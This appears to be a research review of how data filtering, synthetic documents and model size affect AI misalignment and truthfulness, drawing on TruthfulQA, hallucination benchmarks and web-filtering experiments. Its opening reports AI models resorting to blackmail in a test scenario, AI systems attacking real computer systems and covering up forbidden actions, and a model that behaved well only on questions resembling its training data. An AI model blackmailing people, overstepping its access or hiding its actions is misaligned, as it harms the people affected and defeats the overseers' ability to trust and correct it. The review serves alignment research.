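Three million tokens of data that didn't resemble the test matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. The model trained on the smaller dataset also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that revision the rate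 was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents, which allows a closer comparison with *Alignment Pretraining*. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Fiction worked here but had done little for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Model size, the wider range of documents or the later chat training could each explain the difference. These experiments show that general lessons can carry over, but they don't show that the lessons have to come early, because none of them changed pretraining itself.

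Later experience at the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The earlier experiments had also included failures to generalize. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. A score of 9%, or even zero, on one family of questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model will act elsewhere.

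### Good conduct and correct facts

The good examples taught the models a disposition to act well, not more facts. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the unfiltered model scored 11% and the models trained with good examples scored 10 or 11%. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore not evidence for giving encyclopedias and textbooks more weight.

Suppose that a model has learned the false answer to 30% of some set of questions, and that on 10% of all of them it gives the opposite of what it has learned, perhaps to please the user. Its false rate is

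0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

Perfect honesty would lower that only to 30%, because the model would still give false answers where it had learned something false. Training for honesty could lower it further if the model also learned to express uncertainty, but the model is likely to be confident in a widely repeated misconception.

Dispositions also carry over from one situation to another more than facts do. Examples of an AI accepting shutdown can make it more likely to report a security flaw, because both involve deferring to people, whereas a thousand documents on the capital of France don't help it answer a question about vaccines. Scores on the held-out questions improved because those questions called for the same conduct as the matched ones. Questions about misconceptions don't share an answer in this way.

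A developer could instead write documents for each misconception. Writing 2,800 documents would cost roughly a dollar at the price Tice and colleagues paid for commercial models, about $500 per billion tokens. Slocum and colleagues' model typically treated a new claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so 2,800 is within that range. Covering 100,000 misconceptions would take some 200 billion tokens, or about 3.5% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The difficulty is compiling the list and getting every correction right. Any misconception missing from the list would remain uncorrected, and any error by the model writing the documents would appear thousands of times.

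Such corrections would probably work better as documents than as chats. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about the constitution into questions and answers and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and made up less. The researchers suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant invents answers.

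## Limiting model size: TruthfulQA and what happened since

Limiting a model's size relies on the model learning less of its training text, whereas filtering, oversampling and adding documents change the text itself. The evidence for limiting size comes mainly from *TruthfulQA*, on which the largest models gave more false answers than the smallest.

### The original result

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested four families of models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J (an open counterpart of GPT-3) and UnifiedQA, which had further training on question answering. The researchers scored the answers themselves, without knowing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true", each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and counted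 an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5.

The best result, 58%, came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to avoid common myths. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question reached 94%. In all four families, the largest model was less truthful than the smallest. GPT-Neo/J fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. The paper calls this 17% less truthful, but the 17 are percentage points, so the larger model lost well over a third of the smaller one's score. (It also describes the smaller model as 60 times smaller, although the stated sizes give a factor of 48.)

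GPT-3's answers about what happens if you smash a mirror show the pattern. The model with 350 million parameters answered that you smash a mirror. The one with 1.3 billion said that a mirror is reflective glass and that you can't see anything after smashing it. The one with 6.7 billion said the mirror would break into a million pieces, and the one with 175 billion said you would have seven years of bad luck.

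To test whether the wording of the questions made larger models do worse, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer involved a misconception. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. Larger models did better on these matched control questions in every family, so the form of the questions can't explain the decline. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The most plausible explanation is that larger models had learned the misconceptions better.

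### Why the small models scored well

The smallest models gave many answers that were truthful but not informative. The last column of the table shows the share of informative answers that were also truthful.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
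| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 16% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% | 30% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, told to avoid myths | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

On TruthfulQA, about a fifth of the informative answers from GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J were true, for both the smallest and largest models. The small models were more truthful overall because more of their answers were uninformative. The smallest UnifiedQA model nearly matched the most truthful model in the paper, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative. A program that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness, higher than the human baseline.

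Uninformative answers do prevent some harm. The smallest GPT-Neo/J gave answers that were both false and informative to 44% of the questions, compared with 72% for the largest, so someone who cared only about the number of falsehoods might prefer the small model. But the prompt about myths had a similar effect on a large model, GPT-3. It also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. With this prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's share of false and informative answers fell from 79% to 42%, and it still gave more true and informative answers than the smallest model in any family.

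Lin and colleagues concluded that making models larger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them with objectives other than imitating web text. They did not recommend smaller models, and they expected larger ones to benefit more from such training and from better prompts.

### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The choice of questions was biased against the largest GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on that model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. On those untested questions, GPT-3's average score fell from 0.378 to 0.258 over the three smaller sizes, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion parameters. The selection therefore exaggerated GPT-3's decline. It can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-Neo/J wasn't used in the selection and its score still fell from 0.384 to 0.287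 on the same untested questions.

The scoring also favored small models. An answer with no truth value, such as "No" in reply to a question about why veins look blue, received 0.5, which met the cutoff for truthful. Averaging the scores without the cutoff lowers the smallest UnifiedQA model's result from 58% to 41% and narrows the gap between the smallest and largest GPT-Neo/J models from 17 points to 12.

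Other problems matter less for the trend. Lin and colleagues estimated that readers would disagree with 2 to 6% of their judgments, which is small compared with the gaps between models. The researchers used greedy decoding, but GPT-3 showed the same trend when they sampled its answers at random. The test covers only short answers to general-knowledge questions, so it is weak evidence about long reports or specialist advice. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them or on discussions of them, which could partly explain higher scores.

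### The trend reverses

The reversal started with models released soon after the benchmark. On a multiple-choice version, the scores of the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI rose with size. Anthropic's model followed the old downward trend until its developers trained it to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reversal therefore came from post-training, which changed what a larger model did with its knowledge. The improvement with size was slow, and on a straight-line projection, even an OpenAI model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%.

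A public contest then looked for other tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it attracted 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prize. They measured scale by training compute, which usually rises with model size. They attributed the worse performance on only one of the 11 winning tasks to imitation of bad patterns in the training text, and that task involved a logical fallacy, not a false belief. They attributed the rest to misleading examples in the prompt, an easier task that distracted from the real one, or a tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions.

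The preference for memorised text still matters for truthfulness. In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. A model with the same tendency might keep giving an outdated fact after a user supplies the new one. But several of the 11 trends reversed in Google's larger PaLM models, and on one task, which tested resistance to instructions hidden in a text, performance first improved with model size and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a trend seen in small models may reverse in larger ones.

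*Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) compared small and large chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family and the French company Mistral. In both families, the larger model was more truthful on *TruthfulQA*, the opposite of the original result. The evidence is thin because the study used only 30 to 660 questions per task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 54.55%, or 43.94% when its parameters were stored less precisely, which would match 36 and 29 correct answers out of 66. On another test, the smaller Mistral model was better than the larger one at spotting social myths about COVID-19. The result is also compatible with the findings of Lin and colleagues, who mostly tested base models, and suggests that post-training can outweigh the tendency of larger base models to imitate misconceptions.

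### Right answers, wrong answers and silence

Newer tests report wrong answers separately from refusals, which avoids TruthfulQA's problem of counting "No comment" as a truthful answer. Their questions are mostly about obscure facts rather than misconceptions, so they measure errors that come from not knowing the answer.

OpenAI released two open-weight models together, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected version of SimpleQA and covers two of Google's Gemini models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 harder questions, and its prompt includes the instruction that declining is better than being wrong. Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, but Gemini Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku are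 the small models in their ranges. The wrong-answer figures for Gemini and Claude are calculated from other published scores.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither (mostly declined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
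| AA-Omniscience | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |

In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the larger model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only the Claude pair offers any argument for the small model, since Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than Opus by declining almost twice as often. Whether that makes Haiku preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs λ. With a share r of right answers and w of wrong ones, the value of using the model is

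V = r − λw

Haiku beats Opus only if λ is above about 2.1. But Haiku's value falls below zero once λ exceeds about 0.7, so whenever Haiku beats Opus, using no model would be better than using either. Jackson and colleagues set λ to 1 in their index, and note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36.

Small models are not naturally more cautious. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each described 38.8% of people, places and things correctly, but Llama hallucinated (made things up) in 30% of its answers and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined more often. How often a model declines also depends heavily on the prompt and the type of question. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of questions, but it declined almost none on SimpleQA.

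*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 open-weight models, giving each one search results to work from. Accuracy rose with size (a rank correlation of 0.60), but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer had no significant link to size. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models generally got better at declining up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version invented answers much more often, as did the largest Llama 3.

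Base models come closer to the old pattern. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) used the Pythia models, all trained on the same text. When the smaller models ran out of facts, they repeated earlier answers, while the larger models invented new ones. On questions with no correct answer, invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output below a billion parameters and more than 30% above. Repetition is easier to spot than a plausible invention, so the small models' failures do less harm in this respect. But the small models were not more honest, because their output didn't indicate that they lacked an answer either.

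Developers can train a model of any size to decline questions. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, trained to acknowledge when they can't answer, and reports far fewer hallucinations than in open models of comparable size. Such training can also make accuracy scores misleading. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that later versions of Claude Opus answered fewer factual questions correctly than some earlier ones, probably because they declined more often rather than because they had less factual knowledge.

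*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that mistakes build up faster within a long answer from a larger model. On one benchmark, the share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 63% to about 72% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that larger models are less reliable, but its figures suggest the opposite for most uses, because the large model was still far more accurate at the end of its answers than the small model was at the start.

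Larger models also hallucinated less on *HalluHard* (2026), a test of conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and code. Average hallucination rates were 85% for GPT-5 nano, 76% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for GPT-5. Claude Haiku was cautious on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt encouraged it to decline, but its rate on *HalluHard* was 80%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus.

### Toxicity and dangerous knowledge

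*Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, tested toxicity in models of 44 million to 280 billion parameters. When the prompt was toxic, larger models wrote more toxic continuations, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. This resembles inverse scaling on misconceptions, since a model that predicts text more accurately is more likely to continue a toxic prompt with toxic text.

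A size limit would therefore have to be well below 7 billion parameters to reduce toxicity much, and like filtering, it would make the model worse at moderation. Filtering reduces toxicity more for a similar loss in performance. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter hurt their model's predictions about as much as a large cut in size, but it also more than halved the share of harmless prompts that the model continued with toxic text. Gopher's results give no reason to expect a similar reduction from a smaller model.

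Limiting a model's size reduces its dangerous knowledge, but only by reducing its knowledge of every kind. Li asked 93 open-weight models about 1,400 mostly obscure facts and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Filtering is much more selective. The biology filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested lowered MMLU scores by less than two points, while gpt-oss-20b scores almost five points lower than gpt-oss-120b.

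Skills are harder to limit by reducing model size. With a computer terminal available, the smaller gpt-oss model had a rating of 2516 in programming contests, compared with 2622 for the larger one. It fixed 60.7% of a set of real software bugs, and the larger model fixed 62.4%. Hacking draws on similar skills, so restricting developers to the smaller size would probably do little to prevent it.

### Small models trained on textbook-like text

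Since 2023, Microsoft has trained its small Phi models largely on web pages selected for educational value and on textbook-like material written by larger models. If small models are more sensitive to junk text, they should also gain more from this curation. The Phi models reason well for their size but are weak at recalling facts.

A small model's limited factual knowledge can be partly deliberate. Microsoft's 2024 report on Phi-3 gives the result of a particular football match as an example of text to leave out of training, because a small model needs to save its capacity for reasoning. The report acknowledges that the model can't store much factual knowledge and suggests connecting it to a search engine. To keep Phi-4 from guessing, Microsoft added post-training that taught it to decline questions it probably couldn't answer.

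Independent tests show no clear accuracy advantage for Phi-4. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) asked small models questions that they could sometimes answer correctly, and sampled many answers to each. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 66%, compared with an average of 81%. Most of the other models had 7 to 11 billion parameters, so Phi-4's larger size could explain some of its lead.

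*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured how often models commit to an answer when they should abstain. The rate was 35% for the small Phi-4 mini and 20% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but 13% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model did better in four of the five families tested, and the smaller one did better in Mistral's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training text. A fair test would train two models of the same size, one on Phi-style text and one on ordinary web pages, then ask both about common misconceptions. Textbooks written by a larger model could improve the answers, since they leave out much of the gossip and superstition found online, but they could also pass on that model's errors.

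### What a small model forgets first

A size limit doesn't remove facts evenly. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. They modelled the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula explains 60% of the variation among 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In the middle of the range, a tenfold larger Llama model scored about 0.22 higher, while having ten times as many works on the topic raised the score by only about 0.08. Shrinking the model tenfold therefore lowers the score roughly as much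 as dividing the number of works by several hundred. The smallest models Smith and colleagues tested filled in a template with invented authors and titles instead of declining to answer.

Popular misconceptions are widely repeated, while their corrections often appear in far fewer places. If smaller models have more trouble learning claims that are rare in their training text, shrinking a model will remove many corrections before it removes the myths. The smallest models Lin and colleagues tested, with around 100 million parameters, missed many of the myths too. A model that small now has very few uses, and a modern model with several billion parameters has probably learned most common misconceptions.

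### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose that in 2023 a developer or a government had limited models to 7 billion parameters. According to the "Densing Law", an empirical trend that Li discusses, the parameters needed for a given level of ability halve about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would match one ten times its size from a year earlier. Li's own example has a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks, which implies a slower rate of halving about every 11 months. At either rate, the limit would permit much more capable models after a few years.

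Factual recall has not followed this trend. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is not significantly different from zero, while the Densing Law predicted about 15. A method of reasoning can be compressed, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, takes up space however good the training is. A fixed limit on model size therefore restricts knowledge while allowing reasoning to improve, which is a poor combination for truthfulness. The two gpt-oss models already differ in this way. The smaller one scored 91.7% on a 2025 mathematics contest, compared with 92.5% for the larger one, but gave fewer than half as many right answers on SimpleQA.

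Developers can also make models more capable without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that run text through the same layers several times. These models perform better than ordinary models of the same size but store no more knowledge. Longer reasoning has a similar effect. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 37.1% on the mathematics contest at its lowest reasoning setting and 91.7% at its highest.

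A model's size can be ambiguous because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters. A limit on parameters used per token would treat it almost the same as gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion. In Li's data, the total parameter count is the better predictor of how many facts such models know.

Small models need less computing time to train and less memory to run. OpenAI used almost ten times as much computing time to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Search tools can also make up for much of what a small model doesn't know, since models that could search scored nearly 100% on SimpleQA Verified. On the harder questions in HalluHard, web search halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, but only to 30%.

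## Filtering nothing: large and small models on raw web text

A small model can store less of its training text than a large one, so the choice of text should matter more for it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this by training models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw web pages and on filtered versions of the same pages. Most filters improved the smallest model, but larger models, given enough training, did better without a filter.

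The pages came from a version of Common Crawl that holds 240 trillion tokens from before 2023. That is too much to train on repeatedly, so the researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and applied the filters to those. For each version of a sample, they varied the model's size and the length of training, and recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss from any run. They measured loss on C4 and two collections of educational text. All three are cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the test probably favoured the filters.

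### Five filters on the smallest sample

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar checks | 13% |
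| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% |

On the sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text better when trained on all of it than when trained on any filtered version. Larger models reached this point sooner. The 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample showed no sign of catching up with the same-sized models trained on filtered text, except the one trained on text filtered with DCLM-Baseline, even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes over the sample. Results on three easy benchmarks followed the same pattern but were much noisier.

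Scarcity of filtered text explains part of this. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, and repeating text eventually stops helping. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tested 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Large models still did better on the raw sample, though it was still almost seven times as big. The filters also remove a lot of text that isn't bad. The English filter alone discards 72% of the tokens, presumably mostly from pages in other languages.

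A strict filter can make a model less accurate even when text is plentiful. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of Common Crawl text each, using filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. His classifier measured how closely documents resembled web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Once it discarded more than about 60% of documents, text that resembled books began to disappear quickly.

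### Random strings and scrambled pages

Mohri and colleagues kept the whole sample and added junk to it, to separate the effect of junk from the effect of having too little text. One kind of junk was made-up words of three to eight random letters. The other was more Common Crawl pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample.

Random strings and scrambled pages both made the 15-million-parameter model worse. Random strings did less harm at 330 million parameters, and the harm kept shrinking as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, larger models trained with scrambled pages predicted normal text better than one trained without them, except at the largest dose, where loss was still falling when the researchers stopped. A scrambled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together, so it contains some information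 that the original sample lacks.

The scrambled pages did lasting harm only to predictions of a page's first token. A model trained on twice as much scrambled text as normal text lost its advantage on that token, because no earlier text shows whether the page will be scrambled.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, had found similar tolerance in models of GPT-2's smallest size, 124 million parameters. When random tokens made up 20% of the training text, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Average accuracy on four classification tests was 71.3% with 20% random tokens and 71.2% with none. A different noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, lowered accuracy to 69.8%, but the drop disappeared when they put a slightly more flexible classifier on top of the model. These results give little support to Ru and colleagues'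 warning that a model's usefulness may suffer even where its loss barely changes.

### How a large model keeps bad text apart

Mohri and colleagues explain their results with a much simpler predictor, a single matrix. The matrix's rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The training data come from several sources, each with its own pattern, and the inputs from different sources never overlap, so it is always possible to tell which source an input came from. The lowest average error is then

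σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

The σ² values are ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures how much one pattern contributes to the mixture. ρ is the number of independent patterns. The matrix learns only the r patterns that contribute most, or all of them if r is at least ρ.

Suppose 80% of the data is junk with one pattern and 20% is good text with another, and the two patterns are equally strong and unrelated. A matrix of rank 1 can learn only one pattern, and it learns the junk pattern because that lowers the average error most. All of its avoidable error is then on the good text. Filtering out the junk before training eliminates that error. A matrix of rank 2 learns both patterns even without the filter, so filtering doesn't improve it.

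This argument makes the experimental result plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers developed it after seeing the results, it assumes unlimited data, and a language model is far more complicated than one matrix. Still, it is consistent with the results for both kinds of junk. Even a fairly small model can distinguish random strings from English because they look nothing like it, whereas scrambled English is easier to confuse with real English.

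### Smaller models need stricter filters

A developer who limits a model's size should therefore filter its text more strictly. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies also support this. The junk that cut stored knowledge to a twentieth described 100 million invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once in training, so nearly every junk biography contained new facts. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm, presumably because the model could store those facts using little of its capacity.

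Extra training made up for most of the loss, but the model had to train 80 times as long as one trained without junk text. With labels on the useful text, training 24 times as long was enough to make up for all of the loss. These figures are consistent with the finding that raw text gives better results only when compute is plentiful.

Training a small model for longer is a poor substitute for giving it a larger share of good text. When Gu and colleagues trained models of 70 million parameters, the training needed to learn 40% of the facts grew faster than exponentially as the biographies became a smaller part of the mixture. They propose either keeping a random subset of the biographies and showing each one more often, or rewriting the facts more compactly. Both remedies leave the biographies' share of the mixture unchanged but give the model more exposures to each remaining fact, and both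 also worked on real Wikipedia biographies.

They also suggest that small models are a poor guide to what large ones will learn from a source. Developers often choose their training mixture by testing it on small models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. If raw text helps only large models, developers who rely on such tests will tend to choose stricter filters than the final model needs.

All this concerns how well a model learns from good text when bad text is present. For dangerous knowledge, size has the opposite effect. Rathi and Radford, and later Roland and colleagues, found that filtering a subject out of the training text set large models back further on that subject than small ones. Even if a large model keeps papers on pathogens separate from the rest of its training text, it has still learned what is in them.

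### The projection to all of Common Crawl

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb on larger samples. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text did better than RefinedWeb after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never did better on the largest sample. Larger models needed fewer passes, which matters because loss starts to rise again after a hundred or so passes.

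The researchers then estimated how much computing it would take for raw text to win on all 240 trillion tokens. They used the standard approximation

C = 6MN

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, M the number of parameters and N the number of training tokens. Their first estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and their second assumed four passes over the data. Both came out near 10³⁰ operations.

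The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 1/2,000 of what Mohri and colleagues think is necessary. It also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in a little under five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a more cautious forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a tenth of the amount they think is necessary.

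The two estimates agree less than they seem to. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on some 42 passes through Common Crawl, whereas four passes would imply about 170 trillion parameters. On the largest sample, the 1-billion-parameter model needed roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations before raw text outperformed filtered text, so the projection extends more than a billion times beyond that run. It also covers only RefinedWeb, and a better filter might keep its advantage over raw text at higher compute.

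However, the threshold depends on how much text is available. A developer working in a language with few web pages could reach it with far less computing, and heavy filtering might already leave them worse off.

For most training runs today, filtering still improves general performance. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares models of various sizes that use Google's Gemma 3 design and were trained on 172 billion tokens. Those trained on filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tasks than those trained on a random selection. Raw web text is so plentiful that a developer training on only 172 billion tokens has no reason to include the worst of it.

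### Low-quality posts at the end of training

Large models tolerated junk that the researchers mixed into pretraining from the start, but junk added after pretraining can do a lot of damage. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four finished assistant models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk as short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and compared it with long posts that had none. Each mixture contained only about 1.2 million tokens, and a brief round of instruction training followed.

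The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. Higher is better for the first two scores, and lower is better for the risk score, which measures compliance with harmful requests.

| Training posts | Science questions, with reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
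| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even the comparison posts made the model worse, so part of the damage comes from training on tweets of any kind. Making 20% of the posts junk added almost nothing to that damage. Xing and colleagues also defined junk a second way, by having another model pick out superficial or sensational posts. Training on these alone lowered the science score to 67.7, but replacing a fifth of them with better posts brought it back to 77.6.

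Most of the wrong answers came from answering without reasoning first, as one might expect after training on very short texts. Ten times as much instruction training recovered some of the lost performance, but the science score remained about 17 points below the original model's.

These results are consistent with the ones on raw web text. A model trained only on tweets in its final stage has no other text there to distinguish them from, and the good mixtures suggest that a modest amount of other text would have been enough. The experiment gives developers a reason to filter the text they use for updates, but it is much weaker evidence about whether tweets belong in a pretraining corpus.

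### Better prediction, but not necessarily less harm

Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models insulted people, gave dangerous advice or repeated myths. Better performance does not guarantee less harmful output. The quality filters, for example, improved models' answers but increased toxic output.

Loss can also hide a benefit of filtering. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on web pages chosen by quality classifiers. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on science questions usually rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the texts that the classifier was trained to favour. This happens because the classifier picks pages that both resemble those texts and differ from ordinary web pages, so it tends to exclude good writing that looks ordinary.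 A comparison based on loss could therefore count against a filter that made the model more useful. The benchmark results in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* moved roughly in line with loss, but they are too noisy to show whether loss hid a benefit there.

The rank argument fails for false statements. It requires good and bad text to have different inputs, but "The capital of France is" is the same input whether the next word is "Paris" or "Copenhagen". Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen. In a similar experiment, Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which he had altered by one consistent rule, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". When given the original and altered versions of new paragraphs, models of up to 86 million parameters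 preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of cases.

An appendix to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* derives when a filter would help with a false claim, and the result is equivalent to the earlier formula for the false share. The filter helps whenever it keeps a smaller fraction of the relevant false examples than of the true ones. The derivation assumes a large, well-trained model that weighs similar examples, and the result does not suggest that such a model could do without the filter. A very strict filter can still make things worse if it removes nearly every page that states the true answer.

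Mohri and colleagues argue that false pages are too rare in Common Crawl for this to matter much. They took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched for pages with matching keywords and used GPT-5 mini to check whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 refuting pages. Medical genetics questions had 2.80 and 0.23, and world religions questions had 5.89 and 0. Refuting pages made up at most about 8% of the combined total in any subject.

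That is reassuring about exam questions, but the check did not cover topics that attract far more folklore, such as cracked knuckles, vaccines and broken mirrors. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search easier, and few people hold strong mistaken opinions about the topics of a genetics exam. Running the same search on the *TruthfulQA* questions would show much better how often raw web text supports a popular myth.
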